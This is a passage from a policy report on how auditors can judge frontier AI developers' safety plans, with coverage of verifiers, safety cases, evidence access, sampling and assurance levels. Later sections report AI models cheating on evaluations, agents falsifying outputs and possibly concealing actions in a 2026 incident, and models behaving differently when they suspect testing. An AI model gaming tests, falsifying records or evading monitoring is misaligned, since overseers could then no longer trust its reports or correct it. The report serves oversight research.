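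The experiment supports taking the choice of auditor away from frontier developers, or at least having someone else repeat part of the auditor's work. Repeat checks would be easier to copy than random assignment, because there are only a handful of developers and few qualified auditors. A second team could draw its own sample of release records and compare its findings with the auditor's, or rerun a safety test on the same version of a model.

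But Gujarat had a fixed legal limit for each pollutant, and the auditors lied about whether factories met it. More independent auditors wouldn't have solved the problem with Facebook's device makers, because the control only required partners to agree to a policy. PwC would still have found no exceptions if the FTC had picked it at random and paid its fees.

### When company-written plans work

Regulators in other industries also require companies to write their own safety plans. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which draws on food safety, industrial safety and toxic chemicals. Under management-based regulation, the regulator requires each company to study its own risks and plan how to reduce them, instead of telling it which equipment to install or setting a limit on the harm it causes.

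They argue that the approach makes most sense when companies differ too much for one technical rule to fit and when the regulator can't easily measure the result. Frontier AI meets both conditions. But when results are hard to measure, it is also hard to tell a serious plan from an empty one, and a company has a reason to write an empty one when its interests diverge from the public's. A meat processor loses customers if its products make people ill. A frontier developer would also suffer from a catastrophe, but only a small part of the harm would fall on it.

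Lori Bennear tested the approach in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), using data on about 31,000 US manufacturing plants. Fourteen states had adopted such rules for toxic chemicals, and most required plants to plan how to use or release less of them. Plants in those states cut their toxic releases more than plants elsewhere, although the advantage lasted only about six years. This is encouraging because the states generally didn't force plants to carry out their plans. Plants may have found cheap improvements once they had to look for them. Frontier developers may find some too, but planning may not lead them to take expensive measures such as delaying a release. The plants also had to report their releases publicly every year, so outsiders could see whether the planning had helped.

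Offshore oil regulation imposes stricter requirements on the plan itself. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the UK required each operator to write a safety case, a documented argument that it has identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. The regulator must accept the safety case before the installation can operate, whereas the Illinois act doesn't require anyone to accept a frontier developer's plan.

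Even a safety case with outside reviewers can fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case, written by its manufacturer BAE Systems, had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without checking it properly.

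## Adding an outside minimum to the developer's plan

Until a standard exists, the benchmark for judging whether a plan is adequate could come from a licensed private verifier, a government, the EU's Code of Practice, outside critics or an agreement among developers. The choice matters mostly because it determines who decides how much risk is acceptable.

### Verifiers that write the standard

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators that it licenses. Each regulator would write its own rules and tests, and companies could choose a regulator and switch later. To keep its license, a regulator would have to show that its methods achieve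 outcomes the government sets.

In Hadfield and Clark's example on biological weapons, the government sets a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group licenses companies whose work would justify "high confidence" that skilled attackers couldn't use a model to help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. The group decides what high confidence means, reassesses the companies often and adds specific metrics as it learns more.

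The example also shows where the idea is weakest. A government that licenses regulators of self-driving cars can count accidents and revoke the license of a regulator whose clients crash too often. It can't count bioweapon attacks in the same way, so the expert group would have to judge a regulator's methods instead of its results.

Fathom, the policy organization that sponsored SB 813, promotes a version of this idea called the independent verification organization (IVO) model, which Hadfield helped develop. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes IVOs as examining the models directly with their own tools, in addition to checking that developers keep their commitments.

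California considered letting verifiers write the whole standard. The March 2025 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models for three years at a time. Each applicant would have submitted its own plan for auditing developers and dealing with risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Attorney General could have accepted or rejected a plan but not modified it. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have helped a developer defend itself in court.

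According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*, the Attorney General would have considered how rigorous an applicant's methods were and whether it had an adequate plan "to develop measurable standards". An applicant could therefore have won approval before writing those standards. The Attorney General could also have revoked an approval if a certified model caused significant harm. That rule is reasonable for ordinary accidents, but revocation would come too late for a catastrophe.

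Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* raised a different concern, that voluntary bodies could gradually acquire coercive power. Its example was FINRA, the private organization that oversees US stockbrokers. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against FINRA for expelling a firm without adequate government oversight.

### Competition to be the easiest verifier

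Suppose a government licenses two verifiers, one that spends three months on expert trials of each model and one that spends two weeks. A developer in a hurry will choose the quicker one. There are only about five frontier developers, so the slower verifier loses about a fifth of its possible clients and has a strong reason to shorten its trials.

Clark and Hadfield argued in 2020 that private regulators wouldn't compete on quality, because all of them would have to achieve the government's outcomes to keep their licenses. That works if the outcome is precise, but if it is "high confidence", verifiers can compete by interpreting the phrase leniently.

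Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and cite two failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and the law shielded them from liability for their errors. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the US aviation regulator had too little money to oversee the work it had delegated. Hadfield and Clark want governments to monitor private regulators closely and revoke licenses when necessary. They also accept that a competitive market is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a type of AI.

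The shortage of clients is a good argument against a competitive market for verifying frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with roughly five developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Even Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification of everyday harms better than mandatory verification of catastrophic risks.

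In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield argued that the government can't run the tests itself "because the tests don't exist yet", and that a licensed industry of private verifiers would attract the money and talent to invent them. This is a good reason to pay for several testing organizations, but developers don't need to choose among them. A government could license five verifiers and assign one to each developer, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors.

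### Outcomes set by government

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill in June 2026 that combined licensed verifiers with an outcome written into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require each large developer to hire an IVO to check compliance and assess whether its plan and safeguards were adequate. The IVO would propose its own methods, and the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could license it only after finding every element of its proposal adequate.

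The draft considered mitigation adequate if it ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is an outside minimum, but it could be very low. Suppose a model is expected to produce $200 billion in benefits and has a 10 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. It would fail if the chance were 30 percent, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well enough to tell 10 percent from 30.

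Another clause could have produced a firmer minimum by letting the Secretary of Commerce issue rules on "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for managing catastrophic risk. The Secretary could have required every plan to include a particular kind of biological test, or set the test result that triggers stronger safeguards. The power would have expired after three years, which would have limited the damage from a bad rule, though it could also have ended a good one.

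The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it collect fees from verifiers and large developers. The funding matters because an agency without enough experts would have to accept whatever methods the verifiers proposed.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's frontier oversight provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The bill would set uniform national standards for audits and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor can't count on Congress to set an outside minimum soon.

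### Borrowing the Code or a rival's practice

An auditor can also use an existing benchmark. For each important clause in the plan, the auditor finds the matching measure in the EU Code of Practice, or the most careful published practice among competitors, and reports the gap. This takes a few weeks of expert reading and needs no new institution. The auditor chooses the benchmark, normally in agreement with the developer paying for the work.

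The Code is more useful for judging a developer's tests than for judging how much risk it accepts. Comparing the developer with its competitors helps little if they are all lenient. It can also be unfair, because an auditor who combines the strictest clause from each of five companies ends up with a standard that none of them meets. The auditor should therefore choose the benchmark before seeing the developer's results and explain the choice in the report.

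### A safety case with hostile reviewers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model won't significantly help a novice make a biological weapon", and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that someone can examine. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: the model isn't capable of causing the catastrophe, controls around the model would prevent the catastrophe, the model would behave well even though it could cause harm, or trustworthy AI advisers judge the model safe.

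Independent reviewers then challenge the argument by looking for claims the evidence doesn't support, dangers the argument omits and assumptions that stop being true when the model changes. A plan can call for "appropriate testing" without further detail, but whoever writes a safety case has to explain why the testing supports the conclusion.

Anthropic has proposed a similar review. In June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), it called for a law requiring independent evaluators to examine a developer's risk report and publish their criticisms. These would cover the rigor of the analysis, the redactions and any disagreement with the developer's risk estimate. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish their concerns.

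The developer's staff may need months to write a serious case, and the reviewers need experts and access to the model. The case can also become a paperwork exercise, as the Nimrod case did. And the developer chooses the main claim, so it could thoroughly prove a weak one. For example, a case showing that a model can't design a new pathogen without human help would leave open whether the model can help someone make a known one. The reviewers should therefore be able to reject the main claim as too weak. Even then, they can only advise unless a regulator has to accept the case before release, as in the British offshore oil industry.

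### Shared limits on capability

Developers could also agree on a point at which they must all stop and show that their safeguards are good enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed this on November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

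Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

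An auditor would like this measure because it is easy to calculate and leaves little room for opinion. A second team could repeat the calculation on passages the developer had never seen. Developers would have to agree on the text and correct for differences in how their models split it into tokens, but both are manageable.

Jared Kaplan, another co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because a company that had reached the limit could use this trial-and-error training to make its model much better at hacking, and the perplexity score, which measures text prediction, might not improve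 at all.

Agreement would also be hard to reach. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* warns that it is hard to get all frontier developers to agree on how to pace the technology. A developer that stopped at the limit could fall months behind one that had never signed the agreement.

Even with a perfect measure of capability, an auditor would know only when a developer has to justify its safeguards. Somebody would still have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, so this proposal has to be combined with one of the other methods.

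### Separate opinions on conformity and adequacy

An auditor can give one opinion on whether the developer followed its plan and another on whether the plan is good enough. The June federal draft would have required the same verifier to make both assessments and describe any limits on its ability to make them.

The two opinions can differ in confidence as well as in result. An auditor may have excellent records showing that the developer kept its promises but only partial evidence about whether the safeguards work. A single combined opinion would make either the well-supported finding look weaker than it is or the other look stronger.

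With separate opinions, the auditor still has to take a benchmark from the Code, a safety case or a government rule, and name it. If none is suitable for an overall opinion on adequacy, the auditor can withhold that opinion and report specific weaknesses instead. The extra work for an adequacy opinion could range from a few weeks of comparison to a full technical study.

The developer can undermine this approach by commissioning only the opinion on conformity, since the Illinois act doesn't require the other. It could also commission both and quote only the favorable one in its publicity. The auditor can make this selective quoting harder by having the developer agree in advance to publish both opinions or neither.

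### One weak clause under three methods

In an invented example, a company's plan promises: "Before release, we will use appropriate evaluations to test whether the model could help with biological weapons." The company gives its newest model a 200-question multiple-choice quiz. The model scores 71 percent, compared with an average of 68 percent for biologists. Nobody has decided beforehand what score would be worrying, and the company releases the model two days later.

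An auditor who compares the plan with the Code gets a clear result within weeks. The Code requires developers to do open-ended testing and to try seriously to draw out the model's abilities, and a quiz does neither. The auditor can also point to competitors that decide which scores would be worrying before they test. The company may object that it never signed the Code, but the auditor has still identified exactly what the plan lacks. The comparison doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

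For a safety case, the company has to explain why the quiz shows that release is safe. If it argues that the model isn't capable enough to help, reviewers will point out that the model outscored the biologists. The company could instead argue that its filters block dangerous requests, and the reviewers would then try to get past them. If they got useful instructions in 9 of 40 attempts, the case would fail. If they got nothing after weeks of skilled effort, the release might be defensible even though the quiz was a poor test, because the company's argument would no longer depend on the model being incapable.

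When the opinions are separate, the auditor first reports that the company ran a test before release, as promised, and that "appropriate" is too vague to check. If the auditor has only compared the plan with the Code, the second opinion is that the testing falls short of the Code. If reviewers have also broken through the filters, the auditor can add that the company's protection against this risk is inadequate.

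| Method | Result for this clause | Question left open | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the Code and competitors | The testing falls short in specific ways | Whether the model is dangerous to release | Weeks |
| Safety case with independent reviewers | The argument for release fails, or holds because the filters work | Whether the reviewers missed a better attack | Months |
| Separate opinions | The company ran its test; the testing, and perhaps the protection, is inadequate | Depends on the benchmark behind the second opinion | Weeks to months |

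The comparison is the best choice for a first audit because it catches an obviously weak test with little effort. But an auditor relying on it could fail a company that has a poor test and excellent filters, or pass one that has a good test and filters that don't work. When a model's test results are already alarming, the safety case is worth the extra months it takes.

### Whether to wait for better standards

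The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, argued that California's auditing bills "put the cart before the horse" (*BSA Calls for Workable, Risk-Based AI Rules in California*). In its August 2026 letter, BSA warned that approving auditors before the field has matured could favor particular methods and benchmarks. It also objected that the state could designate an auditor whose methods nobody had independently validated.

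Early rules can lock in a poor test. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in one test bank and no more than 5 percent in another. Developers know exactly what to do, but how this affects the quality of their systems is unknown. A company could train its model to recognize the kinds of questions in the bank and still learn little about how the model responds to a clever attacker. Early rules can also be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too limited in scope to change employers' behavior much.

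BSA also worries that states will write conflicting rules. TechNet, another trade group, pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Conflicting tests would waste scarce experts' time. Several governments could license the same verifier, as Hadfield and Clark suggest, so that a single audit can serve all of them.

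The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported the bills, told the California committee that a standing body could keep updating its standards, whereas technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect. Legislators later removed that body from the bill. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also opposes freezing rules in place and prefers competing verifiers that are accountable for real-world outcomes, according to Capitol Releases.

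As alternatives, BSA offers international standards, risk management programs and impact assessments, in which a company examines the possible harms of its own system. These are useful, but companies would write the programs and assessments themselves, and work on international standards for frontier models has barely begun. If auditors wait for those standards, they will keep judging each developer mainly against its own plan, and a company that promised only a quiz will keep getting clean reports. BSA's members also don't all share its position. OpenAI, which BSA lists as a member, supported both California bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

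BSA's objection applies most strongly to laws that prescribe a particular test and to official approval of unproven verifiers. It applies much less to an auditor who names a benchmark, explains its limits and can choose a better one next year. An Illinois auditor could do that in 2028 without a new law, by using the Code and issuing a separate opinion on adequacy. The auditor could make much of the comparison from published plans. Reviewers of a safety case would also need access to the model, the test results and the developer's cooperation, which the Illinois act doesn't guarantee for work on adequacy.

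## Getting the access and evidence to test the plan

An auditor can use published documents to compare a plan with the EU Code, but most of what a plan promises happens out of public view, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence. The auditor therefore has to work out which evidence would show whether the developer kept each commitment, and how much the developer could have influenced that evidence.

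### Evidence for each kind of commitment

If a developer promises in its plan to test for biological risk before each release, the auditor needs the raw results, the date, the settings and the exact version of the model tested, because developers keep many versions and may change a model after testing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest making a statistical signature of the tested model and checking that the released one matches. The auditor can also rerun part of the test, but should agree on the scoring rules with the developer beforehand. METR estimated that the longest task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security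 Institute (AISI) reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. An auditor should therefore read some of the transcripts as well as the score.

A safeguard that works in the lab may be missing from the product. If a developer relaxes a filter, switches on a new tool or sends some users to a different model after testing, the test no longer describes what people are using. If the plan promises a filter against bioweapon requests on every product, the auditor should ask for each product's configuration history, including versions built for single customers, and look for days when the filter was off. With the company's general permission, the auditor could also try some forbidden requests through an ordinary paid account, without telling the company which account.

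To check the security of model weights, the auditor needs a list of every place the company stores them and everyone who can access them. The auditor can compare the list with system logs, then watch an employee who lacks permission try to open a weights file. A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, is stronger evidence than a written security policy. The test should also cover the training cluster and research servers, because a thief who takes the weights from there bypasses the public product's defenses.

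Internal use is harder to check because the auditor has to find models nobody mentioned. One method is compute accounting, in which the auditor compares the computing power the company had with what its known training runs and products used. A large unexplained gap could mean an undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically challenging and expect less intensive audits to take claims about computing on trust. A simpler check is to ask engineers outside the safety team which models they used last month and compare their answers with the company's list.

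Governance commitments are about who made a decision and when. Minutes and approval messages can show that the right committee met before a release, but they rarely show whether its members had read the test results. The auditor should interview several members separately and ask what they knew at the time.

To check incident reporting, the auditor should start with the records where incidents first show up, such as monitoring alerts, security tickets and user complaints, and trace a sample of them forward. The list of reported incidents is a poor starting point because it leaves out any that staff failed to report. If an alert describes something the plan classes as an incident, there should be a dated report to the state, and the state agency can confirm that it received one.

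### Which evidence the developer can shape least

An auditor can rank evidence by how easily the developer could shape it, starting with the easiest:

1. Statements that managers write for the auditor.
2. Policies and organization charts, which describe what the company intends.
3. Interviews, especially if the company chooses the staff or sits in.
4. Records that people and computers produced in the course of normal work, such as emails, tickets and system logs.
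5. Work that the auditor watches or repeats, such as a rerun test.
6. Evidence from outside the company, such as a cloud provider's bills, or confirmation from an expert the company claims to have consulted.

The order also depends on who selects the evidence. A log that the auditor pulls from the full system is much stronger evidence than an extract the company sends, and a private interview with a randomly chosen engineer may be worth more than a folder of edited minutes.

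A developer's written answers are weak evidence, but they can still be useful. When METR tested GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Written answers also commit the company to a specific account, which an auditor can later compare with the logs.

The GovAI paper *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* rates sources of information by how confidential they are. System logs, evaluation results and the reviewer's own tests of company systems get the highest rating, so a company will be reluctant to share them. Inquiries to outside parties are rated low, and access to a model through the public interface is rated as not confidential. An auditor should use these last two sources early, because they are hard for the developer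 to influence and reveal little confidential information.

### How much a sample of records can show

Suppose a plan requires two managers to approve every request for access to model weights, and staff made 1,000 requests during the year. The auditor picks 60 at random and finds both approvals on all of them. If the true share of requests without proper approval is p, the chance of drawing 60 clean records is (1 − p)^60. The auditor looks for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

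(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The 95 percent upper bound on the deviation rate is about 5 percent. If the true rate were higher, a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. The auditor still can't rule out as many as about 49 improper requests among the 1,000.

If two of the 60 records lack an approval, the auditor adds up the chances of finding no deviations, one or two:

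(1 − p)^60 + 60p(1 − p)^59 + 1,770p²(1 − p)^58 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.101

The sample's deviation rate is 3.3 percent, but the upper bound has doubled to about 10 percent. To lower the bound to 1 percent, the auditor would need 299 records with no deviations.

The calculation assumes that the auditor chose the records at random from a complete list and that the records are accurate. It works well for routine controls that staff apply many times in much the same way, such as access approvals, security patches and staff training.

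Sampling doesn't suit release decisions, because the auditor can examine every release and has no need to estimate a rate. If the auditor treated a year's four releases as a sample of the company's usual behavior, finding no deviations in any of them would still leave an upper bound of 53 percent on the deviation rate, which is almost useless. An average rate would also hide what readers most need to know, because one release that ignored an alarming test result matters more than dozens of missing signatures. For each release, the auditor should read the whole file and interview the people who made the decision.

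Random sampling is also bad at finding a single serious breach. If only one of the 1,000 access requests was improper, a sample of 60 has a 6 percent chance of including it. The auditor should also pick some records deliberately, such as every request to copy the most capable model's weights, and report those results separately from the random sample.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how deeply the auditor looked, so Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive them.

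| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor can conclude | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through an interface, with filters on or off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Weeks to a few months | Standard tests and documents show no glaring problem | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to model internals; samples of training logs; decision records; staff across several departments | Months at least | Practice matches policy in the areas examined, if the company isn't hiding anything | About $1 million or more |
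| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Several years | Significant concealment is unlikely | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Continuous | The findings hold even if a well-funded company tried to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

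The researchers recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. AAL-1 was already possible in January, and they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and in protecting their secrets. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

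The two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not yet feasible because nobody had a reliable way to account for all of a company's computing power, or to prove from records which training runs had taken place. The researchers thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

AAL-1 is too weak for an audit against a developer's own plan. The researchers describe it as unable to detect gaps between a company's documents and its practice, which are what a conformity check is meant to find. To give an opinion on whether staff followed the plan, an auditor needs roughly the access of AAL-2, at least for the clauses the opinion covers. In Illinois, the auditor will have to negotiate for part of that access.

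A weakness of AAL-2 is that the auditor assumes the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them. An auditor could correctly report that the company followed its release procedure for its main product and never learn of a more dangerous model that researchers were using internally.

### GovAI's design for a compliance review

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) is narrower than the AAL proposal. It covers only conformity, leaves adequacy to a separate kind of review, and was written for companies that commission a review voluntarily.

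No single type of firm has all the skills a reviewer needs. Law firms, for example, are good at interviewing witnesses but usually lack technical staff. The paper's more ambitious options therefore combine an accounting firm, for its compliance experience, with an evaluation group or other experts. A joint team costs more to set up. Its members may also each assume that another firm is responsible for a finding, so one firm should clearly lead.

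The reviewer's information comes in four tiers:

- Structural sources, such as organization charts and board minutes, describe how the company means to govern itself.
- Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, indicate how it puts those intentions into practice.
- Operational sources, such as staff interviews and meetings the reviewer attends, reveal what people do day to day.
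- Technical sources include system logs, evaluation results and the models themselves.

A reviewer limited to the first tier would learn very little about compliance. The paper's "minimalist" option still uses only that tier, with no set schedule and only a public acknowledgment that the review took place. Such a review would be cheap, but announcing it could reassure the public far more than the evidence justifies. In the comprehensive version, the reviewer uses all four tiers every 12 months.

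The reviewer also needs a way to check the plan's promises. One option is to grade the company against each sentence as written, which is simple but leaves vague clauses open to argument. Another is to turn each promise into specific controls and test a random set of them. If a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after release, the controls might include two named monitors and a quarterly threat review. A third option is to grade how well developed each process is, from improvised to fully managed, but that could reward a company for polished procedures when one quick repair would have done more good.

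Turning the plan's promises into controls is usually the best choice because the auditor can test controls. But if the company writes the controls, it can quietly weaken the promises, as Facebook did when it replaced its checks on device makers with a signed policy. Before testing each control, the auditor should compare it with the original clause in the plan.

The paper's options for reporting range from complete secrecy to a detailed public report with follow-up actions. A company can also give different readers different versions, such as a summary for the public and the full findings for its board. Secrecy may make staff more candid, but it gives outsiders no assurance. Illinois audits can't use the most secretive options because the law requires a redacted public copy.

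Employees may withhold information from the auditor, regardless of what the company decides to publish. They may fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement or stand to gain financially from a release. Private interviews and anonymous surveys can help, and so can a written statement from the company that its confidentiality agreements don't stop staff from answering the auditor.

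### What outsiders obtained at OpenAI in 2026

Most outside evaluators have worked with much less access than AAL-2 requires. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most had only an ordinary user's access, and that a few government institutes had seen more, such as models' written reasoning and internal documents.

A deeper inquiry followed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including their unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

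They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the data. By their estimate, this was worth about $400,000, more than the low estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. An auditor who had to pay that much might examine less, and one who relies on the company to pay has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The contract should therefore set the amount of computing before work begins, so the company can't reduce it if the findings are unfavorable.

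The inquiry was limited to seven agreed questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. It excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the security breach extended and how good the company's own investigation was. None of the questions covered whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework, so the inquiry provides a lot of evidence about the agents' behavior but wasn't an audit against the plan.

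OpenAI also controlled much of the evidence. The investigators couldn't search its infrastructure directly. They also couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and cut off access even for its own researchers. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 agent records, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, it invited them back twice and provided a much broader set of records.

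To check the final set, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. An auditor can check any records a company supplies the same way, by starting from events known from another source and seeing whether they appear in the records.

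There was too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The researchers saw no specific case of the model lying to them, but they couldn't rule it out. An auditor in the same position should at least repeat the important analyses with another company's model and personally read a random sample of the records.

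The agents had also deliberately falsified outputs in over 7 percent of the records, although every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot. Auditors usually worry that a company's staff will alter a log, but with AI agents they also have to consider whether the model could have altered it. They should prefer logs stored on a system the model couldn't reach.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a high-level account of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. In return, the front page states whether any important redaction went unexplained, so the public can judge how much the redactions matter without seeing the redacted information. An Illinois auditor could ask for the same arrangement.

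The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They wrote that this concern had influenced some of their judgment calls on drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Any auditor who enters by invitation faces the same pressure. Legally requiring audits reduces it, but only partly if the company can hire a different auditor next year.

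### Security, confidentiality and legal privilege

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An auditor who learns where a company's security is weak becomes another target for thieves. The GovAI paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

Other industries have ways of reducing this risk. An auditor can read sensitive files on the company's premises, on a device that records every file opened. The company can divide the work so that no one person sees everything. In mergers, a "clean team" examines confidential information but takes no part in business decisions where it could misuse what it learned. These methods take time, but they resolve most objections to showing an auditor decision records or samples of logs.

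When an auditor tests a model, the developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train the next model on them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system called PySyft, which runs tests on secure hardware without either side seeing the other's secrets. So far they have used it only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

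In US law, attorney-client privilege generally lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of a lawsuit, but the company may lose that protection if it shows them to an outsider. A developer may therefore refuse to give an auditor a lawyer's memo on whether it broke its own plan. The auditor usually doesn't need the memo, because privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, such as the date of a test or the contents of a log. The developer can give the auditor records of those facts and a list of the withheld documents with their dates, authors and general subjects.

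A company could also hire a law firm to run the whole review, which might make the findings privileged. Privilege could encourage staff to speak freely in an internal investigation, but it is poorly suited to a public audit because it would give the company a legal reason to keep the results secret.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume that the missing evidence would have been unfavorable, which is called drawing an adverse inference. They also want a fair process for settling disputes. Without one, an auditor could treat a reasonable refusal to hand over model weights as a sign of guilt.

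### When a model suspects a test

Rerunning a test normally gives an auditor strong evidence because the auditor controls the test, but the evidence is weaker if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently. The UK AI Security Institute found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December 2026 research.

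A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for cases in which suspicion did change behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these cases made up 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts in an automated audit, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how the model's behavior changed, or by how much. An auditor needs that information, because a model that becomes slightly more polite during tests is a much smaller problem than one that hides a dangerous ability.

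An auditor can estimate how much a model changes its behavior when it recognizes a test by giving it the same task in two forms, one that looks like an exam and one built from real work records. If the model breaks a rule in 1 percent of the obvious tests and 6 percent of the realistic ones, the 1 percent figure is a poor guide to its normal behavior. A small difference is less conclusive, because the model may have recognized both forms as tests.

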